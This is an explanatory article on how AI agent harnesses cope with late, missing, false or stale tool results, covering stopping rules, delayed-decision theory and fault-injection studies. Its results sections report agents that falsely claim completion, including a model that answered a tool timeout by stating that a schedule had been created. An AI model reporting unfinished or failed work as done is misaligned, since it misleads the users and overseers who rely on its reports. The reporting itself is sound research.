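# Late, Missing and Outdated Tool Results in AI Agents: How They Affect Decisions to Continue, Check or Stop

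## What does an agent do with a tool result, and who decides that it stops?

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task by operating other software. The model itself only produces text, so to change a file, look up an order or send a payment, it writes a request in an agreed format. Another program carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result, then writes either another request or a closing message. Agents write and release software, answer customers and run office systems, and one task can take hundreds of requests.

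Tool results are most of the evidence an agent has about what its requests did. After each result, the agent can continue the task, check again, or stop. The choice is fairly easy when results are prompt and accurate. But networks lose messages, jobs run past their time limits, and services report success for work they have only queued. Most experiments on how agents respond to these problems date from 2026.

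### The loop

In *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with the formula Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness), where LLM stands for the language model and the harness is the program around it. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs whatever the reply asks for and sends back the result. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) adds that the harness also determines what happens when a reply breaks off, the network drops or a person presses Stop.

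The model's request to run something is a tool call, and the text that the harness returns is the tool result. Both go into the context, the running record of instructions, messages, calls and results that the model reads before each new reply. In outline:

```
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(call)      # the harness waits here
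        add result to context
```

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for a diagram in a project's README file, and the model replies with a call to print the file. Codex runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. Each request is stateless, meaning that Codex does not rely on the server to keep earlier ones, so the prompt has to contain everything the model is to take into account.

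The model does not run between one reply and the next request, so it does not wait for a tool in any ordinary sense. If a job finishes in that interval, the model can take that into account only after the harness has added a line to the context and made another request.

Developers use "turn" in two senses. In GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, and in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a turn is one model reply plus the resulting tool runs. Bolin and Joshi use the word for everything from a user's message until control returns to the user. Joshi calls one reply with its tool runs a step, so a turn is the series of steps until the harness hands control back. By Joshi's definitions, one of Anthropic's examples is a single turn of four steps: the agent runs some failing tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, and then reports in plain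 text that they pass.

### Effect, delivery, decision

When a tool call acts on the world, its effect happens at time *e*, its result enters the context at time *r*, and the model makes its next decision, by writing its next reply, at time *d*. In the outline above, the harness waits at the marked line until the tool returns, so if the tool returns only when its work is done, *e* ≤ *r* < *d*. Exact delivery means that each result arrives complete and matched to its call before the agent's next decision.

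The order can fail in several ways:

- With *delayed delivery*, *r* falls after *d*: the agent has had to decide at least once without the result.
- With *reordered delivery*, the results of several calls arrive in a different order from the calls.
- With a *dropped result*, *r* never comes. The effect may have happened, may never happen, or may still be on its way.
- A *false result* arrives in time but misstates the effect, for instance by reporting as done something that has not happened.
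- A *stale observation* was correct at *r*, but the world changed before the agent acted on it.

A model seldom receives a record in which a tool call has no result, because the model's interface can forbid it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires the results to come first in the message that follows the calls, before any other text. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* explains that a request fails with an error if any call lacks a result. A harness that has no tool output to return must therefore write a result itself, for example that the command timed out, that it is still running in the background, or that the user refused it. Joshi counted 21 distinct outcomes for a tool call in the code of Crewroom, the desktop harness from which most of the catalogue comes.

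These stand-in texts can be false. When Joshi ran a command in Crewroom with a three-second limit, the harness reported a timeout, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held the turn open for 45 seconds. This broke Joshi's rule that a harness should either kill a command that overruns and report that it did so, or move the command to the background and track it until it ends.

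Handling results that arrive out of order is partly a matter of tracking which result belongs to which call. Codex puts the same identifier on a call and its output, so they can be matched regardless of which call finishes first. Joshi also describes a simpler alternative, a first-in, first-out list of open calls, which marks the wrong call as finished if the second call finishes before the first. Anthropic's development kit avoids some of these problems by running read-only tools in parallel and tools that change something one at a time.

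### One deployment, six deliveries

Suppose a team asks an agent to upgrade its checkout service from version 2.3 to 2.4 and to announce the release in the company chat once customers have it. The agent has one tool that deploys a version, one that looks up which version is live, and one that posts a message.

| Delivery | What the model reads before its next reply | What customers have at that moment |
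|---|---|---|
| Exact | "2.4 deployed" | 2.4 |
| Delayed | "Deployment started, job 81"; the outcome comes some steps later | 2.3, or a mixture |
| Reordered | "2.4 deployed", and below it "live version: 2.3" | 2.4 |
| Dropped | "No response after 120 seconds" | 2.3 or 2.4 |
| False | "2.4 deployed", though the service has only queued the job | 2.3 |
| Stale | "2.4 deployed", true ten minutes ago; a colleague has since rolled it back | 2.3 |

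The model receives the same text whether a delivery is exact, false or stale, so it cannot distinguish these cases by reading the text more carefully. Distinguishing them requires a fresh observation, or information about how the deploy tool behaves and who else is working on the service.

In the reordered case, the agent requested the deployment and the lookup in a single reply, and the harness ran both at once. The lookup finished first and found 2.3. The harness then stored the results in the order of the calls, as Joshi recommends, so that every replay of the session comes out the same. As a result, the record looks as if someone had undone the release. Each result is true and sits beside its own call, but the text doesn't show which result is older.

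In this example, continuing means posting the announcement. This is the correct choice when the result is delivered exactly, and it happens to be correct when results are reordered. If the result is false or stale, the agent tells the whole company about a version that customers do not have. If the result is delayed or dropped, the announcement may be wrong in the same way.

Checking means calling the lookup tool, which takes one more step. A lookup exposes a false or stale result immediately if its own answer is up to date. It helps less when the result is delayed, because "2.3" is also the expected answer for a healthy deployment that has not finished. The agent must then decide whether to call the tool again.

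An agent stops by replying without a tool call. The reply "The deployment is still running and I have not announced it" is accurate, but the task will be completed only if something starts the agent again when job 81 ends. Joshi found that several harnesses do this by opening a new turn with a notice that the background job has finished. Without such a notice, the announcement goes out only if a person comes back and asks about it. A harness that checks only for tool calls treats this accurate reply the same way as a false "2.4 is live and announced."

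### How a loop ends

An agent's run most often ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic's kit, Codex and Copilot all work this way. GitHub describes its program as purely mechanical and leaves the model to decide when to stop.

Other harnesses run the loop until the model explicitly ends it by calling a finishing tool. Copilot has a version of this for unattended work. Its software always sends one signal when the loop ends, and sends another only if the model has marked the task as complete. In "autopilot" mode, if the loop ends without that mark, the program inserts a message urging the model to continue and restarts the loop.

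A cap on steps, spending or time can also stop a run. Anthropic's kit sets no limit on steps or spending unless the developer asks for one, and Crewroom stops at about 100 steps. A cap keeps a runaway agent from going on forever, but reaching it gives no information about the task. *MANTA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that handles this by making one last model call, without tools, when the budget or time runs out. The model must then give its best answer from what it has gathered, and the harness records why the run stopped. If a deploying agent were cut off this way just after the message "Deployment started", it would have to write its report without being able to check whether the deployment had finished.

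A developer can also take the decision to stop away from the model. In the loop that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents as canonical, ordinary code tests after every step whether the goal has been met, and only that test can end the run as a success. After three steps without progress, the loop escalates to a human. Such a test needs a signal it can check. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about robots, points out that a computer command returns an exit code, a number marking success or failure, while the physical world provides no such signal. The paper's harness therefore runs a separate evaluation tool.

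Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, compared how agents continue or stop in 17 widely used frameworks, the software libraries from which developers build agents. In 13, the decision rests on a signal that the model generates: a response without a tool call, a call to a finishing tool, or a fixed phrase such as "CAMEL_TASK_DONE". In three, the framework's own code makes the decision. The documentation for the last, CrewAI, gives a cap but no rule for normal completion. The researchers chose the frameworks for coverage, not at random, so these counts describe well-known tools and don't estimate how common each arrangement is across the field.

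They also read the source code of five runtimes inside finished products, including voice assistants, home automation and a coding agent. All five check whether tool calls are present, but the details affect how they handle missing results. In Pipecat, a voice framework, a tool that returns an empty value triggers no further model call, so the agent stops responding. LiveKit Agents, another voice framework, treats a tool that returns nothing as needing no reply. Joshi advises replacing an empty result with a sentence such as "completed with no output", which at least keeps the loop running. OpenHands, the coding agent, marks a run "finished" whenever the model replies with text alone. It has a separate status for stuck runs, but an agent that stops calling tools halfway through a task is still marked "finished".

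### How reliable is the model's signal?

If the model's output decides when the agent stops, stopping at the right time depends largely on whether the model can tell how far along it is. Wang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The only requirement they added was that the agent end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but the task unfinished, or completed. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and checking its state. None of these tests delayed or withheld tool results, so the tagging errors occurred under roughly exact delivery.

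Of eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, four hardly ever supplied the tag. Among the other seven, the older ones went wrong at the middle stage, between the first action and completion. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, both running without reasoning, were correct at 90.6% or more of the points before any action and at 87% to 89% of the points after completion, but at only 5.8% and 11.5% of the points in between. The deploying agent is at this middle stage when version 2.4 is live but not yet announced. Across the five models that did worst at this stage, 82% to 90% of the well-formed wrong tags gave a stage the task had already left, and the rest marked the task complete too early.

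Newer models have largely closed that gap, but they are less accurate once the task is complete. After the researchers removed a wrapper that made all of GPT-6 Astra's tags unreadable to the strict scorer, the model was right at every mid-task point but at only 48.1% of the points after completion. Claude Opus 5 scored 94.7% mid-task and 63.6% at completion. When either model was wrong at completion, it named an earlier stage. Many of these errors came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved, which looks like caution, though Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that. In a loop, underrating progress is less harmful than declaring completion early, because it wastes some steps rather than leaving the work undone.

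Models can also become more likely to signal completion when the task is no closer to being finished. In a second set of tests, on scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues left a task half finished, withdrew the tool for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Some of these reports may have meant only that the model had nothing left to do. A harness that hands a slow deployment to a background process creates a similar situation, and it cannot tell whether such a report means that the task is finished or only that the model's part is.

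The effect of such errors depends on the rule for ending the loop. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on twelve two-step tasks in a simulated environment, running each task six times per model under each rule, for 576 runs per rule. When a reply without a tool call handed control back to the user, the agents completed 53.8% of the tasks. Another 45.5% of the runs, nearly all the failures, stalled because the agent replied when it should have acted, and control passed to a simulated user who had nothing to add. When the model also had to attach a stage tag, and a missing tag ended the session, completion fell to 40.8%. Missing tags ended 22.7% of those runs, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%.

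The 45.5% is an average over eight models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026: GPT-4.1 and its mini version, two DeepSeek V4 models, GLM-5.1 and three Qwen models. Their results varied widely, with Qwen3.6-27B stalling in 12 of its 72 runs and DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini in 46 each. In an ordinary chat, the user can easily fix such a stall by typing "go on", but an agent working overnight has nobody to do that. Agents also end turns while a job they started is still running, which looks the same as a stall from outside.

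Wang and colleagues also tested software that read the state of the environment and sent the model back to work as long as the task was unfinished. Completion reached 81.1% when the message also told the model to use default values for anything it had not been given. Without that instruction, completion was 40.8%, and 59.0% of the runs stalled. Detecting unfinished work seems to have been of little use until the message also removed the model's reason to ask for missing information. The method also requires someone to write a separate completion test for each kind of task. For the deployment, the test would have to look up the live version and search the chat for the announcement, and both lookups can return late, empty or outdated results.

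## What can be inferred from a result that is late or missing?

An agent that relies on late results can go wrong even when every result was correct at the time it was produced. Suppose an agent has to bring a service from zero to ten servers. At each step it reads how many servers are running and adds one if the number is below ten. With current readings, it adds ten and stops. If each reading is three steps old, the agent reads 7 when ten servers are already running, so it keeps adding servers and stops at 13.

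An agent that needs *N* servers adds *N* when readings arrive on time and *N* + *k* when they are *k* steps late. The excess depends only on the delay, so it is proportionally largest when the target is small. With a three-step delay, an agent that needs one server adds four.

Letting the agent also remove a server whenever the reading is above ten does not help much, because it starts and stops removing servers too late. With a three-step delay, the number of servers swings between 7 and 13 for as long as the agent runs.

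A better method is for the agent to count its own pending requests. If the latest reading shows 7 servers and the agent has made three requests since then, it can count ten and stop on target. But this assumes that every request succeeds. If one request in ten fails, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the last three did, which leaves the service short of servers. To find out, the agent has to wait three more steps for the readings to catch up, and then add any missing servers.

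### What the agent has to remember

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set *S* of states, a set *A* of actions, a reward for each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action, so an agent that can see the current state does not need to remember anything that came before.

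With a delay of *k* steps, the newest state the agent has seen is *k* steps old. The current state depends on that old state and on the agent's actions since then, so the agent must remember both. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) showed that a process with delays can be turned into one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. For a constant delay, each new "state" consists of the last delivered state and the *k* actions since, which gives |*S*| × |*A*|^*k* combinations. In the server example, with two actions and a three-step delay, there are eight cases for every original state, and with 20 possible actions and a five-step delay, there are 3.2 million.

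A constant delay poses the same problem for an agent whether its actions take effect late or its observations arrive late. For example, a server that starts at once but appears in the readings three steps later is equivalent to one that takes three steps to start and appears immediately. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) uses this equivalence to consider only late observations.

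The growth in cases makes planning difficult. In *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007) proved that some delayed problems have no equivalent ordinary process with fewer than about |*A*|^*k* states. They also proved that planning under a constant delay is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof starts from problems in which the agent never sees anything and must choose all its actions in advance. A long enough delay puts an agent in the same position. In their experiments, methods that planned over the full set of combinations became infeasible beyond a delay of five steps.

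Walsh and colleagues describe a simpler strategy, the "wait agent", which does nothing after each action until the result arrives. This is safe where standing still is possible, but it is slow, and adding ten servers would take 40 steps. Another simple strategy is to treat the last reading as current, as the overshooting agent does. Walsh and colleagues note that this can work reasonably well when the delay is small compared with how much the state changes.

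Control engineers sometimes deliberately keep using an old value. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in physical control systems, Du and Chan (2026) treat a timed-out model call like a lost network packet, keeping the last setting in force until a new one arrives. In their design, a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable in the meantime, but the agent adding servers has no such controller.

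Walsh and colleagues propose simulating the pending actions. Starting from the last known state, the agent assumes that each action since then had its most likely outcome, and acts as if it were in the resulting state. Counting pending servers is a simple case. If outcomes are certain, the method is exact, and it is also fast when the number of states is finite. If each action has its most likely outcome with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a situation is at most γδ*R*/(1 − γ)², where *R* is the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the error is at most 0.9 if δ is 1%. If δ is 10%, the limit rises to 9, which guarantees almost nothing because no situation can be worth more than 10.

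A harness like the one in Codex sends a language model every earlier call and result with each request, but the model still has to infer what the pending calls have probably done. This should often be fairly easy, because a file edit or a deployment usually has one likely outcome. But uncertainty grows with the number of pending actions. If each action independently has a 90% chance of going as expected, the chance that five all do is only 59%.

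When delays are random, the agent also may not know how many of its actions a reading already covers. Suppose it has requested ten servers and reads "8". The reading may be two steps old and every request successful, in which case the agent should do nothing. Or the reading may be current and two requests have failed, in which case the agent should request two more. With a timestamp on the reading, the agent can tell which case applies.

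In a separate result, Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht also reduce random delays to an ordinary process. If delays vary independently up to a maximum of *k* steps and every reading has a timestamp, the agent must consider |*S*| × (1 + |*A*| + … + |*A*|^*k*) cases. With 20 actions and a maximum of five steps, this is only about 5% more than for a constant five-step delay. Without a maximum, the number of cases is infinite. Delays can also depend on the state or on the previous delay, for instance when an overloaded service answers everything slowly, and then a slow answer is evidence about the state.

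### What silence shows

When no result has arrived, the request may have been lost on the way out, the action may have been carried out but its confirmation lost on the way back, or the job may still be running. All three look the same to the agent. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines knowledge so that a participant knows a fact only if the fact holds in every situation that would look the same to it. By that definition, the agent doesn't know which of the three happened, but it can still estimate how likely each one is.

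Take the chance that the result is lost. Let *p* be the share of results that never arrive, and let *S*(*t*) be the chance that a surviving result takes longer than *t* (this *S* has nothing to do with the set of states). After silence until time *t*,

P(lost | silence until *t*) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *S*(*t*)).

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 results are lost (*p* = 0.05) and the delays of the other 950 follow an exponential distribution averaging 10 seconds. After 30 seconds, about 5% of the 950, or 47 results, are still to come. Of the 97 results that have not arrived, 50 are lost, or about 51%.

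Now suppose that the delays are spread log-uniformly between one second and one hour, so that a delay of 1 to 10 seconds is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 seconds. A tool that sometimes looks up a record and sometimes rebuilds a project might behave this way. After 30 seconds, about 555 of the 950 results that will eventually arrive are still outstanding, and the chance that a missing result has been lost is only about 8%.

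| Silence so far | Chance of loss, exponential delays averaging 10 seconds | Chance of loss, log-uniform delays from 1 second to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 13% | 7% |
| 30 seconds | 51% | 8% |
| 1 minute | 96% | 10% |
| 10 minutes | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 30 minutes | over 99.9% | 38% |

The loss rate matters as well. With exponential delays and *p* = 0.01, the figure at 30 seconds falls from 51% to 17%.

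These are chances that the result is lost, which does not mean that the action failed. Suppose that half of all losses are lost requests and half are lost confirmations, and that every request that arrives takes effect. If delays are exponential and no result has come back after 30 seconds, there is a 26% chance that the request never arrived. In the other 74% of cases, the action has happened or is about to, and simply resending the request would repeat it.

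A timeout is a rule for treating a call as failed when no result arrives within a set time, and choosing a sensible one requires knowing how the delays are distributed. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, judge such rules by how fast they detect real failures and how well they avoid false alarms. If a developer accepts giving up on 1% of the results that would have arrived, the timeout should be 46 seconds for the exponential delays above and 55 minutes for the log-uniform delays. With the log-uniform delays, a 30-second timeout would give up on 58% of the results that would have arrived.

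These numbers can be estimated from past calls, but the estimates can be misleading. If a harness has always cut calls off at 30 seconds, its logs don't show what would have happened if it had waited longer, and both distributions may look harmless in them.

*On Quiescent Reliable Communication* (Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, 2000) considers systems in which processes can crash, links can lose messages and delays have no known limit. It proves that no method can both guarantee delivery and eventually stop sending in such systems, unless the sender has an extra mechanism for detecting failures. Without one, the sender may either give up on a recipient that is still running or keep sending to a crashed one forever. The paper's solution is a failure detector called Heartbeat, named after the regular signals a process sends to show that it is still running.

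Tools can offer something similar. If a deployment service sends a signal every ten seconds, the agent can notice a problem when a signal is late, without knowing how long a deployment takes. But the signals only show that the service is running, and a deployment can be stuck while they continue.

### When failures take longer than successes

Contrary to the assumption so far, the length of the wait is often related to whether the action succeeded. A service may confirm a success at once but retry a failing operation several times before reporting the failure.

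Suppose that 90% of actions succeed, no results are lost, and delays are exponentially distributed, averaging 10 seconds for successes and 60 seconds for failures. The probability that an action failed rises from 10% at the start to 58% after 30 seconds without a result. About 96% of the results that have arrived by then are successes, which overstates the success rate because most failures have yet to arrive. If failures return faster than successes, as when a service rejects invalid requests immediately, the probability of success rises as the agent waits without a result.

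An agent that has to decide while some results are outstanding can't assume they will resemble the results it already has. Suppose it may release a program if at least 95 of 100 tests pass. So far 90 have passed, one has failed and nine are still running. If the nine pass at the same rate as the rest, the program will meet the threshold. But a test stuck in an endless loop has failed without ever returning a result, and the nine may include several of those. The agent can be certain only that between 90 and 99 tests will pass. It should release the program only when 95 have actually passed, and it can reject the program as soon as six have failed.

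*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops a statistical version of this rule for finding the best of several customer-service setups. A language model scores every case immediately and cheaply but with some bias, and human auditors check a sample and report back later. For each setup, the method calculates a range that should contain its true quality, and it stops when the bottom of one setup's range is above the top of every other's.

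Pending audits widen the ranges. If *P* audits of a setup are pending after *N* evaluations, and every case had at least a probability π of being audited, the method adds *P*/(π*N*) to each side of the range for the correction that the audits supply. With 10 pending audits, 500 evaluations and π = 10%, the method adds 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to block most decisions. After 5,000 evaluations, it adds 0.02. With this allowance, the chance of picking the wrong setup stays below a limit fixed in advance. A harness could enforce such a rule in code. The guarantee fails if the method treats the outcomes of pending audits as known.

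Ao and colleagues assume that, given what is known when someone requests an audit, the time it takes does not depend on its outcome. Slow failures violate this assumption, but this affects only the estimate of how much longer the decision will take. The ranges and the stopping rule do not depend on the assumption, because the allowance covers pending audits whatever their outcomes.

That estimate depends more on the longest delays than on the average delay. In a run of at most 300 steps, there is a 95% probability that the extra wait will be no longer than the delay that only one audit in 6,000 exceeds. If no audit takes more than 10 steps, the decision comes at most 10 steps late. If delays are exponentially distributed with an average of 10 steps, the 95% limit is 87 steps.

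Ao and colleagues also tested the method with live models and artificial delays, using GPT-4.1 mini to score DeepSeek-V3.2 against GPT-5 nano. The method picked the better model in all 60 trials, and the median extra wait was between zero and three steps, depending on the type of delay. This was an easy test, since DeepSeek-V3.2 got everything right and GPT-5 nano got only about 7% right. The waits could be much longer when the two setups are similar in quality.

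### The Two Generals problem

Waiting and careful counting still leave some uncertainty. The Two Generals problem is the classic argument that, in one important respect, more messages cannot remove it. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

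General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A does not know whether the message arrived, so B sends back a confirmation. B then does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A would not know whether that last message arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose some plan works with a certain number of delivered messages, and take the smallest such number. It is at least one, because B can't hear of the plan without a message. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice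 of the smallest number.

The generals have the same problem if every message is certain to arrive but may take any length of time, so late results alone are enough to cause it. Letting the generals attack at different times does not help, because no plan can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

However, a high probability is achievable. If A attacks regardless and sends three messengers, each with an independent 5% chance of capture, B misses the plan about once in 8,000 attempts.

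An agent faces this problem when two parties must either both act or both hold off. Suppose a new checkout service works only with a new payment service, so customers cannot pay if only one of them changes. If the teams in charge can communicate only over an unreliable channel, no exchange of messages guarantees that they will switch together.

Most tool calls require less coordination than the Two Generals problem. An agent that wants a single payment made needs only one truthful receipt to confirm that the payment went through, and it can then move on. The payment service doesn't need to know that the agent received the receipt. The Two Generals problem also doesn't rule out reliable delivery over a channel that loses only some messages. *A little knowledge goes a long way* (1987) proves that several methods of doing this are correct, including the Alternating Bit protocol. In that protocol,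 the sender labels messages 0 and 1 in turn and repeats each one until a confirmation with the same label arrives. The receiver uses the label to recognise and discard repeats.

The agent has no guarantee of learning the outcome by a given time, because every receipt may be late or lost, and so may every answer to a follow-up question. Repeating the request avoids this problem only if the service recognises repeats, as the receiver does in the Alternating Bit protocol. If the service does not recognise them, checking the outcome before repeating the request is not enough, because the original request may still take effect after the check.

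An agent can stop once it gets its receipt, but even with labels, the service cannot detect whether the receipt arrived. A repeat request may therefore still be on its way, so it may not be safe to delete the label.

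## How much do late and missing results lower task success?

A timeout usually harms an agent's work less than an incomplete or incorrect result, as long as the agent can request the result again. If the missing result was the only copy, success can fall to zero. The evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately cause failures and measure how well agents cope. Most of the timeouts in these tests are error messages that arrive promptly, so the tests provide much less evidence about results that arrive late.

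### How fault injection works

A test program sits between the agent and its tools. It forwards most calls unchanged, but on selected calls it alters, delays or withholds the result. The researchers run the same tasks with and without these faults and compare the outcomes.

Suppose the deploying agent looks up the live version of the checkout service, and the correct result is "version 2.4 on 3 of 10 servers". The test program can interfere in four main ways:

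- *Timeout:* it returns "request timed out", so the model can see that something went wrong.
- *Delay:* it holds the correct result back for, say, 30 seconds. The model then reads exactly what it would have read anyway.
- *Truncated result:* it returns only "version 2.4", which looks like a finished deployment.
- *Wrong value:* it returns "version 2.4 on 10 of 10 servers".

Timeouts and delays are timing faults, while truncated results and wrong values are content faults. A timeout gives the agent an obvious reason to call the tool again, unlike a wrong value that looks plausible.

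### Timing faults compared with content faults

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old models by late 2026, on 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. Gupta ran 80 trials with each type of fault. Agents completed 79 with timeouts, 78 with partial results, 75 with rate limits (refusals because of too many requests) and 77 with a mixture of faults.

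Timeouts therefore barely lowered task success, but the comparison with partial results rests on a single trial. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and observes that agents sometimes gave up instead of retrying. A gap of four trials in 80 is weak evidence for that ranking.

Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a much larger difference between timing and content faults in *AgentCheck*, which tested five agent configurations on ten scenarios for each fault type. The agents handled 43 of 50 timeouts acceptably, but only 95 of 200 cases in which the data was outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. An agent handled a timeout acceptably if it acknowledged the problem and did not invent a result, so it could pass without completing the task.

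All seven failures on timeouts came from Llama 3.3 70B. In one, a tool for checking a schedule timed out, and the model reported that the schedule was valid and had been created. When Mazumder and Lia added software that retried failed calls, Llama's score on timeouts rose from 3 to 10 out of 10. Its score on outdated data did not improve, going from 4 to 3, because the software responds to errors and outdated data does not produce one.

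Faults in messages between agents show a similar pattern. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested teams of agents built on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Tasks failed in 73.4% of runs with message timeouts and 85.5% of runs with partial messages. Among the failures with complete records, 76.2% of those from partial messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with none of those from missed deadlines. The scoring explains part of the gap, because it can require evidence missing from the partial message. In one such run, the team was marked as failing even though its answer was correct.

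These timeouts lowered success far more than Gupta's did, probably because the teams often had no way to get the information again. In a set of web administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues dropped the message that carried the collected evidence to the next agent. Teams with a second route for that evidence still succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, while teams without one never succeeded. When the same kind of loss came earlier, while an agent was still using its tools, teams without a second route succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs. An examination of the DeepSeek runs showed that success after an early loss depended on getting the information again from a later tool result.

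### MCP-Injector and the effect of model size

The faults in a test need not resemble those that agents meet in practice. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tried to base the mixture on real failures. Their program, MCP-Injector, works with any tool that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They had GPT-4o classify 57,240 bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public tool projects, and then drew faults in the proportions they found:

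| Fault | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Explicit error, such as "access denied" | 71.2% |
| Wrong or malformed content | 19.1% |
| No response at all | 8.2% |
| 30-second delay | 1.5% |

About 91% of the draws were permanent failures, so every later tool call in the run failed in the same way. Bug reports probably overstate how common permanent failures are, because people seldom report a glitch that disappears. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe the mixture as a stress test.

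The researchers tested gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI, on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. Three repetitions gave 450 runs with faults and 450 matching runs without. Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored the answers. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. Yet depending on the model and framework, 88% to 97% of runs with faults still ended with an answer, compared with 95% to 100% of runs without.

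Iannillo and colleagues report these scores for the whole mixture, not for each fault type, so the 60% fall does not measure the harm from late results. Only about seven of the 450 runs would have had a delay, and about 37 would have had a call that never returned. The delays should have done little harm, because the typical run made two tool calls, and 30 seconds on each would add one minute to a run that could last 50 minutes.

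After a faulty call, the agents tried a different tool 57% of the time, called the same tool again 21% of the time and otherwise gave their final answer. Iannillo and colleagues examined reasoning from gpt-oss-120B in which the model often attributed the failure to the parameters it had passed and tried again with small changes, but never identified a fault as permanent. In one run, an agent called the same broken tool 12 times in a row.

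According to the paper's subtitle, scale does not provide fault tolerance. The larger model finished fewer runs than the smaller one under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but also without them (96.9% against 99.1%). Faults lowered the larger model's completion rate by 2.2 percentage points more, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nearly all of its unfinished runs hit the time limit, and it tended to write longer outputs, which take more time.

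Both models are estimated to have kept about the same share of their fault-free answer quality score, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 39 percentage points worse for the larger model to 37 points better. The two models also scored about the same without faults, so the larger one had little extra ability on these tasks that could have helped.

A more basic problem is that agents could not recover from most of the faults. If every tool call returns "access denied", even the most capable model can only say so or answer from memory. The scoring penalised agents for honestly reporting the failure. One agent explained that it could not reach the map service, offered to try another approach and scored zero. Another made no tool calls, converted units from memory and scored 9.3 for task completion. The experiment therefore found no advantage for the larger of two related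 models when tools stayed broken. It did not test whether stronger models handle a temporary timeout better, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent.

### AgentChaos alters the model's replies

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim based on their tool AgentChaos, that an agent's architecture, not its model, determines its robustness. But AgentChaos intercepts replies from the model's interface before the harness reads them. It can cut a reply to 30% of its length, empty it, replace it with an error or change the tool call it contains. The results therefore show what happens when the model's output is damaged, not how a model responds to a late or missing tool result.

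The researchers tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.8. One system, MapCoder, passes work through a fixed sequence of planner, coder and debugger. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, faults lowered MapCoder's score by 46 to 49 percentage points with every model. Three other systems' scores fell by 15 to 25 points.

In the table on the project's page, MapCoder is the most fragile system with all four models, but the order of the other three systems varies. Of those three, EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the most with GPT-5.2. This contradicts the page's claim that the ranking is identical for all four models.

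AgentChaos also found that truncated and empty model replies did more harm than errors and timeouts, which agents usually detect and retry. This agrees with the tests of tool results, though a truncated model reply may be half a program, which is a different problem from a lookup result with a missing field.

### Which delays were real?

| Test | Form of the timing fault |
|---|---|
| Gupta | Error text; the tool does not run |
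| Mazumder and Lia | Error text with the code 408, in place of the result |
| Iannillo and colleagues | A real 30-second wait, or a call that never returns |
| AgentChaos | Timeout faults in the model's replies; a separate setting adds a real wait |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real network delays in one set of runs; missed message deadlines in the main set |

Gupta's program returns the timeout message without running the tool, so a retry can never book the same flight twice. After a real timeout, a retry could, because the first booking may have gone through.

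Real delays also have more varied effects than a single error message can represent. When Zhou and colleagues delayed network traffic by a fixed amount, 58.3% of the runs had a late message and 41.7% had a timeout. The same delay can therefore leave the receiving agent with a complete message or with none, depending on the time limits in the surrounding software.

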